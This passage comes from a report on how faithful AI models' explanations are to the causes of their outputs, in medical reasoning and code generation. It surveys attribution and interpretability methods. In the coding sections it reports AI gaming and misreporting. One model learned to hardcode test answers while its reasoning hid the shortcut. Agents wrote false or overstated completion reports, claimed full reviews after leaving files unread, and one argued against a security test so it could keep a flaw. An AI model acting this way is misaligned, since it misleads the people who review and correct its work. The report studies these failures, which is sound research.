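Many of the models in these studies are small or old, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to stronger models. Most of Xu and colleagues' open models have between 7 and 14 billion weights, and their closed models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and Claude Haiku 4.5. Linzmayer and Elhadad's study offers some encouragement, since GPT-5.4 was the hardest to mislead and the larger of the two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in 94% to 98% of its chains. But training a model to reason at length does not reliably fix the problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a chain-decoupling rate of only 50.9%, well below the average. The difference came mostly from cases in which the answer changed and the chain still did not reflect the edit, which made up 35.8% of its total.

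GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these medical tests, and its chain of thought is hidden. The evidence on recent closed models therefore covers only the explanations they show to users, and can't establish whether the hidden reasoning of the best current models is faithful.

There is even less evidence on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer when it works from real patient records. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed methods for judging clinical reasoning and found faithfulness the least covered. The review, which was not exhaustive, identified one clinical study that removed facts to test their effect. That study used multiple-choice questions, as did the studies by Xu and by Bolla, which appeared at about the same time as the review. Experts can rate the quality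 of free-text reasoning about a long record, and several scoring schemes exist for this. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), by the same three researchers, sets out one such scheme and warns that a high score is not direct evidence of the process inside the model.

A long record also makes unfaithful reasoning harder to notice. An exam question fits in one paragraph, so a reader can compare it with the explanation line by line. A hospital record may contain hundreds of notes, including an old mistake that staff have copied forward until it looks like an established fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad propose testing models by placing such errors in the notes that a clinical agent retrieves. For the pneumonia patient, researchers could add a copied line reading "tolerates penicillin" to some versions of the record and see how often the recommendation changed to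 amoxicillin. They could then check whether the chain mentioned that line and whether the doctor could find it there.

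## Can a coding model give a true account of the faults in its code?

A programmer who doubts a model's explanation has an advantage over a doctor, because she can run the code. Suppose a model builds a database query by joining pieces of text, then explains that the query is open to SQL injection. She can try the attack, and if it works, she has confirmed the explanation without needing to know anything about the model. But the test doesn't show why the model joined the text.

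Some faults are harder to establish than this one. Passing a test doesn't prove that code is free of faults, and nobody can tell whether code implements a requirement correctly without knowing what the programmer wanted. But programmers had ways of dealing with these problems long before language models.

### Five kinds of fault

The table gives an example of each main kind of fault, set in the hospital's software. The last column lists evidence that would help distinguish the possible causes.

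| Fault | How to confirm it | Possible causes | Evidence that would separate the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requirement: the code lists patients admitted this month instead of those discharged | Compare the output with what the programmer wanted | Ambiguous wording; a requirement missing from the prompt; a long prompt in which the requirement had little effect | The saved prompt; new runs with clearer wording or less surrounding text |
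| Invented function: the code calls `db.safe_lookup()`, which does not exist | Build the program or search the library's documentation | An older version had the function; another library has a similar one; the name resembles many real names | Old documentation; new runs with the current documentation in the prompt |
| Security weakness: the query joins text | Attack the program or analyse the code | Unsafe code in the training data or the project; a request that left out security | A match with public code; new runs after repairing the project's code or asking for security |
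| Unstated default: a dose calculator assumes 70 kg when the weight is missing | Run it without a weight | A common convention in training data; a gap in the requirements; a standing instruction to avoid error messages | The saved instructions; new runs with a rule for missing weights |
| Code fitted to the tests: the calculator stores the right answers for the tested patients only | Try patients who are not in the tests | Training that rewarded passing tests; a prompt that demanded it | New runs without access to the tests; a comparison with an earlier version of the model |

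Outsiders can rarely make the last of these comparisons, because it requires a copy of the model from before the training in question. The other experiments show what makes a fault more or less likely, but they can't recover the random draws behind a particular line of code.

For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts read the records of 120 failed attempts, 20 from each of six models, to look for causes. Kimi-K3 treated the written specification as complete and left out any defence it didn't mention. When one of its own tests exposed a security problem, the model argued that the test was too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the wrong versions of programming interfaces, a fault closely related to inventing a function. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the public project's implementation. Claude Fable 5 copied such code word for word, including the vulnerability, more often than any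 other model.

A word-for-word match with public code is good evidence that the model learned the fault in training. The diagnosis of Kimi-K3 is less certain. The record shows that the model wrote an argument against the test and then left the flaw in place, but it might have left the flaw there even if it had not written the argument.

### How often models write insecure code

Published rates of security weaknesses in AI-written code vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another in which 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI tools had at least one detectable weakness. The rate depends heavily on the detection method. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier check of code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which an automated scanner found the weakness under study in 18%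 of the samples and human reviewers found it in 74%.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory-safety error, such as reading past the end of a block of data. They removed the code at each place, described what it should do and had agents write it again. To compare success rates, they made two versions of each task, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. An attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the old error did not crash it.

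GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. These success rates don't apply to everyday programming, because the researchers picked places where people had already made mistakes. The gap is more useful because the two versions differed only in the security of the similar code, so that difference must have caused it.

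Sun and colleagues also ran 96 tasks in which agents wrote a new web application beside existing ones that they did not need to consult. The security of the neighbouring applications still made an average difference of 7.8 points. But kinds of weakness that could not occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects. This suggests that the agents reproduced particular patterns, rather than doing worse work in general because the surrounding code was untidy or insecure.

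Telling the model to be careful about existing code, or giving it a general reminder about security, helped only partly, and gaps of 11 to 32 points remained in the C and C++ tasks. A programmer whose file already contains queries built by joining text should therefore fix them before asking a model for another query, even if she also asks for secure code.

### Asking a model why it wrote the flaw

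After agents wrote vulnerable code in the insecure C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues asked three of them why they had implemented it that way. In 75% to 79% of cases, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. These explanations come closer than most self-explanations to being confirmed as causal, because the paired experiment independently shows that such code influences the models.

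It still doesn't show that the models can report what caused their faults. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 9% when the surrounding code was secure to 58% when it was insecure. If insecure surrounding code never prevented a failure, it caused about 49 of every 58 failures that occurred alongside it, or 84%. A model that always gave the surrounding code as the cause would usually be right, even with no information about its own computation. Sun and colleagues didn't ask GPT-5.6 Sol for explanations, so the 84% can't be used to check the other models' answers. The agents could also still see the record of their work when they answered, including the files they had opened, and an outside reader could have guessed the reason from the same record.

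To check an explanation, a researcher could repair only the code it cites and run the task many times. If the model then includes the safety check far more often, the cited code did influence the original output. The researcher could also measure how often models cite existing code when they write something secure, because the explanations are less informative if models cite it either way.

Such checks are rare in software research. Le and Le, in *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, reviewed 59 studies of explainable AI in software engineering and found none that fully validated the faithfulness of its explanations. Forty-three did no validation at all. Of the 37 studies of language models, a category in which they include small older models, only four did partial validation.

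Researchers have begun to adapt the tests of written reasoning described earlier to programming. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) replaces a model's visible reasoning with filler, scrambled text or wrong content before the model writes data-analysis code. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) has models write new answers from shortened reasoning and measures how many remain correct. These tests can show whether the reasoning contributes to working code, but they aren't designed to show whether a statement in the reasoning correctly identifies the cause of a particular fault.

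A model's account of its code can be checked more directly when the code is fitted to the tests, because the shortcut is visible in the program. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for passing tests it could see. It often learned to write a lookup table, a list of the tested inputs with their correct outputs. In the same way, a dose calculator tested at 10, 20 and 30 kg could pass by storing three doses, without calculating anything.

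The model's reasoning often contained only generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had tried to solve the problem. Modified training methods made the model mention the table more often, but didn't necessarily stop it from using one. The experiment tested one small model and encouraged the shortcut, so it shows that such omissions occur but not how common they are in commercial products.

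### Explaining vulnerable code

Models do much better when the question is about the code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models explain what was wrong with 251 functions from real projects. A rater gave each explanation up to two points each for correctness and comprehensiveness, judging it against the public record of the vulnerability. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.942 across the two scales and received full marks for 93.6% of its explanations.

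That test was easy in some respects. One person did all the rating, and the models may have seen the public records in training. All the functions were vulnerable, so a model wasn't penalized for finding fault with everything. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) also tested models on safe code, and the leading ones wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of it. A model may therefore give a reviewer a convincing explanation of a flaw that doesn't exist.

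In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 describe 30 C and C++ functions from seven angles, such as memory access and control flow. One reviewer rated 97.6% of the 210 explanations as fully correct, and the other rated 99.5%. The researchers had told the model to describe only what each function does and not to call it safe or vulnerable.

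One function in the study comes from QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. The function reads an item from a list without checking the item's position, so it can read past the end of the list. GPT-5.4 correctly described the function as having no visible check. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the code and asked for a verdict, it classified the function as not vulnerable. The description is true of the code, but it can't explain that verdict, because a missing check is a reason to classify the function as vulnerable.

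The same gap appeared across the full test of 526 functions. GPT-5.4's verdicts were 68.3% accurate from the code alone and 65.4% accurate when it also received its own descriptions. Trad and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, which was 67.9% accurate when trained on the code alone and 75.5% accurate when trained on both the code and the descriptions. The descriptions evidently contained useful evidence, but they did not improve GPT-5.4's own verdicts.

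The scores in both studies measure whether an explanation is true of the code. Neither study tested what made a model flag a function, and the models had not written the functions, so they had no reasons for writing them. A score of 1.942 out of 2 or 99.5% is good evidence that a model can help a programmer understand a flaw, but it doesn't show whether the model can explain why it would write the same flaw itself.

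A model can also reach a correct verdict because of the wrong parts of the code. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) studied smaller models trained to detect vulnerabilities. It used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In one example, the model correctly flagged a function whose fault was in line 4, but lines 3 and 5 had contributed most to the verdict. Attribution methods have weaknesses, so this is an estimate of the cause.

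### Reports on finished work

A coding agent usually writes a summary when it finishes, and a busy programmer may read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, about 61 per session. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves most things out, so the omissions matter only if knowing about the missing actions would have changed the reader's decision.

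False claims are a more serious problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports with records of the agents' work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They call these claims unfaithful, but they checked only whether the claims matched what the agent did and found, not whether they matched what caused its output. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and results for company software may differ.

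Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims from cases where an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged it. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had made real changes. In one case, a program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. The errors came back because every command began with a comment, and the routine discarded such commands. In another case, an agent reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

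Another 25 of the claims stated an unproven cause as fact. One agent blamed a single component for an audio program's failure to produce sound, although its observations did not rule out several others. Anyone with the program could have tested this claim by replacing only that component. A programmer who wants to know why a closed model made a choice cannot run such a test.

Agents also fail to mention work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Runs with misleading reports were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

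This problem persists in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Customers who use the models outside Codex may not get this improvement.

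Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building or improving other agents. The records did not support nine of the agents' reports, all of which claimed completion. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. With only 21 such reports, though, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no conflicts even if the true error rate were 13%.

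Another model can check a coding model's report against the record of its work, if that record survives. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra do this. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. It found 87% when guided by the researchers' list of common errors, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful.

### Comments, commit messages and silence

Suppose the agent in the earlier example had submitted the unsafe query with the comment "Input already cleaned, so joining text is safe". The reviewer can open the cleaning function and see that the comment is false, but the mistake may still be why the model joined the text. To find out, she would have to correct the agent's note about cleaning and run the step again several times.

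A commit message is the short description that a programmer or agent saves with a change. If an agent writes "Fixed injection, all tests pass", the reviewer can look up which tests ran and on which version of the code. She also needs to know whether any of them attempted an injection, because a hundred passing tests that use ordinary surnames would not show that the fault is fixed. If the agent adds that it chose a placeholder "for security", she can confirm that the placeholder is secure, but not that the agent chose it for that reason.

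She can conclude very little if a model gives no warning. In the insecure C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final response for only 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet when asked whether the code contained any bugs, the same models identified the flaw in 64% and 76% of cases, respectively. Asking for a separate review is therefore worthwhile, provided that the reviewer tests what it finds. Sun and colleagues asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so their figures don't show how often the question would produce false alarms about safe code.

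## What can be learned by changing the input and comparing the outputs?

A programmer who wants to know why a model built a query by joining text can change the prompt, run the model again and compare the code, without relying on the model's own account. A hospital can test in the same way whether an allergy letter affected a recommendation. Attribution methods use such comparisons to score each part of the input. Most of them need only prompts and replies, so they work on closed models, but gradient methods need the model's weights.

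### One prompt scored in three ways

Suppose a prompt has two parts. Part A is the function name, `find_patients_by_surname`, and part B is an instruction to escape user input, so that the database treats characters such as quotation marks as plain text. The model writes a safe query. The programmer then runs the model with each combination of the parts and measures how similar the new code is to the original, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

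| Parts in the prompt | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

Even with both parts, the similarity is only 0.9, because of random sampling.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time. Removing A lowers the similarity from 0.9 to 0.3, so A scores 0.6. Removing B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, so B scores 0.4. These scores add up to 1.0, but the two parts together raised the similarity by only 0.8. A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.2, so the remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and leave-one-out includes it in both scores.

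LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes parts at random many times and fits a simple formula to the results:

similarity ≈ w₀ + w_A · a + w_B · b

Here a is 1 if the prompt contains A and 0 if it doesn't, b is defined the same way for B, and the weights w_A and w_B are the scores. If the four versions above count equally, the best fit gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.3. LIME normally gives more weight to versions that resemble the original prompt, which can change the scores. *TokenShapley* (2025) describes a similar method, ContextCite, which traces a generated answer back to sentences in the model's input but takes a lot of computation to apply to single tokens.

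Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. A part's score is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could join the prompt. For part i in a set N of n parts, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of parts already in the prompt, v(S) is the similarity they produce, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. Two parts have two possible orders, so each has a weight of ½:

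A: ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

B: ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The scores add up to the total gain of 0.8 because the formula divides the shared 0.2 equally between A and B. It also gives equal scores to parts that always contribute equally and zero to a part that never changes anything.

Shapley values can detect the overdetermined causes described earlier, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose a retrieved guideline and a colleague's note both favour amoxicillin, and let v be 1 if the model recommends it and 0 if it doesn't.

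| | Neither | Guideline only | Note only | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Removing the note stops the recommendation if the model needs both texts, but has no effect on it if either text is enough. These two situations call for different repairs, but the Shapley values are the same in both and give credit to both texts.

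When a model samples its outputs randomly, Shapley scores may not add up to the total gain if the software reruns the model each time a combination appears in the formula, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP*. Storing and reusing one result for each combination makes the scores add up again, but it can make the model look more predictable than it is.

The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle, because each extra part doubles the number of combinations to test. Most software therefore tests only a sample. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead trained a smaller model on a language model's prompts and responses. The smaller model scores the sentences of a new prompt without querying the original model. This takes much less computation, but the scores are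 based on patterns in past responses, and the researchers describe them as observational, not causal.

### Turning text into a number

Shapley's formula divides a number among the parts of the input. An X-ray classifier produces a number, such as the probability of pneumonia, but a language model produces text. To apply the formula to generated text, an analyst must first choose a number to represent the text, and that choice can reverse the result.

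In the example, A scored higher than B on overall similarity. Suppose the programmer cares only about security, and scores the code 1 if it escapes the surname and 0 if it doesn't. If the model escapes the surname whenever the prompt contains B and never otherwise, B scores 1 and A scores 0. Both results are correct, but the first measures overall similarity and the second measures only security. General similarity measures are risky in safety work because a dangerous difference can be very small. A safe query and an unsafe one may differ by only a few characters, and so do doses of 500 mg and 5,000 mg.

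Researchers compare outputs in many ways. Naudot and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini on lists of symptoms, converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and compared those numbers. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model as a judge. Attributions were less stable when the judge scored a whole new answer for every combination of sources, so the method splits the original answer into key points and has the judge score how well each source supports each point. This is more stable and takes less computation, but it measures which sources justify the answer, whether or not the model that wrote it relied on them.

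### FeatureSHAP

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., December 2025) introduced FeatureSHAP, a Shapley method for programming. It scores meaningful parts of a prompt, such as a requirement, instead of single tokens. This makes the scores easier to read and requires less computation, since a prompt of 200 tokens might have only eight parts.

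FeatureSHAP first splits the input into parts. For a prompt in English, GPT-4.1-mini divides the text into segments without changing the wording. For code, a parser separates the function's first line from the statements that follow. FeatureSHAP then deletes different combinations of parts, runs the model on what remains and compares each output with the original output. It uses CodeBLEU to compare the wording, syntax and data flow of code, and BERTScore to compare the meaning of summaries. Finally, it calculates a Shapley value for each part and expresses it as a share of the total.

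The researchers tested it on writing and summarising Python functions, using three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and the closed GPT-4.1-nano. Nobody knows the true contribution of each part of a prompt, so they inserted text that should contribute nothing. This was either nonsense, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar, or a segment from another task. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. For comparison, they used random scores and, for the segments from other tasks, importance scores that GPT-5-mini estimated for each part after reading the prompt and output. The table gives the average share of importance that each method assigned to the inserted text, as a range across the four models.

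| Inserted text | Task | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Writing code | 1.0–2.9% | not tested | 16.1–18.0% |
| Nonsense | Summarising code | 1.7–4.9% | not tested | 17.3–19.4% |
| From another task | Writing code | 0.9–2.5% | 1.4–2.8% | 14.6–17.0% |
| From another task | Summarising code | 1.7–3.5% | 2.2–3.1% | 16.3–19.0% |

FeatureSHAP easily beat random scores, which are a weak baseline. GPT-5-mini did almost as well as FeatureSHAP. It had the lower average in three of eight comparisons, although statistical tests favoured FeatureSHAP in six and found no significant difference in the other two. GPT-5-mini ran no experiments on the model, but it could spot a misplaced requirement just by reading the prompt. This test therefore barely distinguishes a faithful method from a plausible guess.

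The researchers didn't compare FeatureSHAP with leave-one-out, LIME, or TokenSHAP, the earlier method they built on. Leave-one-out would have given the inserted text the ideal score of zero in every case, because the researchers kept only cases in which that text made no difference to the output. The study shows that FeatureSHAP assigns little importance to text with no effect, but it doesn't show that FeatureSHAP ranks the influential parts correctly.

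Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their own academic network. They call the participants practitioners, but 48.6% were PhD students, 21.6% were master's students and 18.9% worked in industry. Each participant rated six explanations for faithfulness and usefulness on five-point scales. The median rating was 4 for both, though one code-writing example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

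For the faithfulness question, participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts had also mattered most to the output. They had no way of knowing what had influenced the model, so their answers measure plausibility. They also saw no other highlighting, such as GPT-5-mini's, that might have seemed equally convincing. One participant worried that they would accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the other requirements.

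### Gradients and generated code

Gradient methods leave the prompt intact and measure how fast the score of an output token would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. One calculation backwards through the layers gives the gradients for every input token, so the method takes much less computation than testing combinations of tokens. But it requires the model's weights, and a tiny change to the numbers may not correspond to any real change in wording.

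*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that displays such scores for generated text as a heat map. The tool can compute the scores by removal or by either of two gradient methods. Another language model then turns the heat map into a written explanation, which someone also has to check.

In a research preview called *Code Gradients*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2024) used gradients to trace generated code back to its requirements. In one example, they asked the open model CodeLlama for a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The code never checked for a number, and that requirement had the lowest gradient score. When they told the model to pay close attention to that requirement, it corrected the code.

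One method scores each input token by its largest gradient for any output token. It takes the average or maximum of these scores within each requirement, then prompts the model to rewrite its code with attention to the lowest-scoring requirement. On 164 short Python problems, with four models of 1 to 13 billion weights, using the maximum raised the share of problems solved by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Choosing a requirement at random changed the share by −3.1 to +2.5 points.

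These figures include rewrites of code that was already correct and so had no unmet requirement to find. North and colleagues also tested rewriting only the code that had failed, which is a fairer test. In that test, random choice did as well as or better than the maximum-gradient method for three of the four models. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from giving the model a second attempt. The experiment didn't directly measure whether the requirement with the lowest gradient was the one that the code failed to meet.

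Later research has mostly taken other approaches. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) studies Python scripts that models generate from building regulations. It removes one word of the regulation at a time and measures how much less confident the model becomes in the script. This method avoids comparing two texts, but it requires token probabilities, which many closed services don't return. *CodeCircuit* (2026) tries to use the model's internal computation to judge whether code is correct.

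*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) works on existing code. In one version, two language models argue over whether to link a file to a requirement, and a third decides. This can work regardless of who wrote the code, but a convincing link shows only that the file fits the requirement, not that the requirement caused a model to write it.

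### Removing findings from a patient's case

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, removed findings from patient cases. Their main test used 500 cases and five open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They selected eight findings in each case and ran the models with all 256 combinations of findings kept or removed. The models chose from a list of diagnoses, so the researchers could measure how strongly a model favoured one diagnosis over its closest rival instead of comparing texts.

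They looked for interactions, in which findings together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The calculation for two findings is the same as for the code prompt, where 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 gave 0.2. Most interactions made clinical sense. For example, evidence for pneumonia should weaken the case for asthma. Five medical reviewers judged 130 strong interactions and found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In one invalid case, the absence of recent travel increased a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Because the sample was chosen to include suspicious interactions, 11 in 130 is not an overall error rate.

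Testing findings one at a time took 9 runs per case and detected none of the 11 invalid interactions. Testing pairs as well took 37 runs and detected 4. Adding groups of three took 93 runs and detected all 11, but only because the researchers had used that same analysis to identify the 11. Testing larger groups might reveal more.

Deleting a finding can also create an unnatural input. A note that doesn't mention chest pain is different from one that says the patient has none, and a real doctor would rarely leave out such a finding. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 cases, replacing each finding with "not specified" instead of deleting it. Suspicious interactions fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case for BioMistral and from 0.61 to 0.14 for OpenBioLLM, so most of the apparent faults in these two models came from deleting the findings. For Qwen, suspicious interactions fell only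 from 2.38 to 2.17 per case.

A finding can also have a large effect without changing the diagnosis. In one case, the family history included myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. Removing it reduced the ratio between the probability Qwen gave that diagnosis and the probability it gave the next most likely one by a factor of about 13,000 (9.50 on a logarithmic scale), but myasthenia gravis still ranked first. A hospital that compared only the final diagnoses would have concluded that the family history had no influence.

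### Changing a fact

A counterfactual edit replaces a fact instead of deleting it, which usually leaves a more realistic case. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changed the model's answer about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In a different question, changing the patient from a 24-year-old man to a woman did not change the answer.

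An unchanged answer is a fault only if the edit should have changed it, and most of the edits in the study by Xu and colleagues described earlier should not have. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that change the right answer. One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidneys clear less than 30 mL of blood per minute. A question describes a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 mL per minute and asks which of several painkillers needs a lower dose. Lingshu-32B, an open medical model, mentioned his clearance and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then returned to a general concern about weak kidneys and chose tramadol.

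The 28 models averaged 63.6% on questions about fixed cases and 45.1% on questions with changed facts, and every model did worse when the facts changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 87.7% and 69.9%, but it answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of the linked pairs. On average, models were right 57.7% of the time when a warning applied and 37.1% when it no longer did. When they wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of responses. So even when a model states the relevant fact correctly, that is weak evidence that the fact decided its answer.

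An answer that does change is harder to interpret. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the changes after the gender swap are not, on their own, evidence of bias. They then reanalysed an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than rewording. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

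Their method can still find real effects. For example, it detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. Measures based on probabilities proved much more sensitive than counting changed answers, which misses a fall in an answer's probability from 95% to 85%. A hospital that tests whether an allergy letter affects a recommendation should also try a reworded letter and repeat the original prompt several times.

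### Scores that disagree or give no reason

Different attribution methods can rank the same facts differently. *ProMed* (2025) added irrelevant details, such as the patient's zodiac sign, to 100 medical exam cases. Shapley values scored 96.0% on a measure of whether the top-ranked fact was clinically relevant, while a method that tested each fact individually scored 80.2%. But clinical relevance is a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful method should give the zodiac sign a high score if it influenced the model.

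*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) assesses faithfulness and plausibility separately. In one of its cases, a description of a stroke also mentions that the patient wears reading glasses and has seasonal allergies. The paper tests faithfulness by deleting and inserting words, and plausibility by checking how many of the top-ranked words come from the clinical sentences. Across six models, two versions of Shapley attribution showed a modest but consistent trade-off, so neither was best in every respect.

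Even an accurate score measures only how much a part of the input influenced the output, not why. If the allergy letter scores close to zero, the model may have overlooked it, treated it as outdated, or found the same allergy elsewhere in the record. The recommendation would be likely to take the allergy into account only in the last case. Changing the letter's date or deleting other mentions of the allergy could help distinguish some of these possibilities.

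An outsider testing a closed model can change the text she submits, but she usually can't remove the provider's standing instructions or edit the hidden reasoning, and she can't retrain the model without the medical texts that pair pneumonia with amoxicillin. All three affect the output for every version of the prompt she tests, so she can't measure their effects by comparing those outputs.

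## What can be learned from the computation inside the model?

Someone who has a model's weights can record the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, and can alter them while it runs. She can then investigate causes that no change to the prompt would reveal. For example, if the allergy letter was in the prompt and the assistant still recommended amoxicillin, she might be able to tell from the numbers whether the model lost the allergy information early on or kept it to the end without using it.

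Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers and produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer, or about 147 million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. People can interpret few of them individually.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To look for information about a penicillin allergy, she could run the model on 1,000 patient records, half of which mention the allergy, and record the activations h at one layer. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for records with the allergy and low for the others. If the scores also separate new records, the activations contain information about the allergy. Researchers usually measure this separation with the AUC, the chance that a random record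 with the allergy scores higher than a random record without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUC doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the input contains the word "penicillin", the model's activations will reflect that word whether or not it affects the recommendation.

Probes also find only what someone looks for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that splits activations into parts without being told what to find. It learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum:

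h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises the network for rebuilding h badly and for using many features at once. There are usually far more features than activations, and one autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B has 16,384 features for 2,560 activations. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is most active and label the feature, for example "drug allergy". The label is a hypothesis, and even a correct label doesn't show that the feature affected any answer.

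### Activation patching and attribution graphs

Activation patching tests whether activations affect a model's output by copying them from one run into another. Suppose two prompts contain the same letter, except that one reports a penicillin allergy and the other a latex allergy. A researcher reruns the latex prompt but replaces the activations at one layer with those from the penicillin prompt. If the recommendation changes from amoxicillin to doxycycline, those activations can affect the choice of drug. Two related methods are ablation, which switches off a component, and steering, which adds a feature or other direction to the activations. As with changes to a prompt, a backup route can hide a component's effect.

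An attribution graph is a map of how parts of the computation influence one another. To draw one, researchers replace some of the model's components with a stand-in built from sparse features, which imitates them approximately. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of the connection from feature s to feature t as

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

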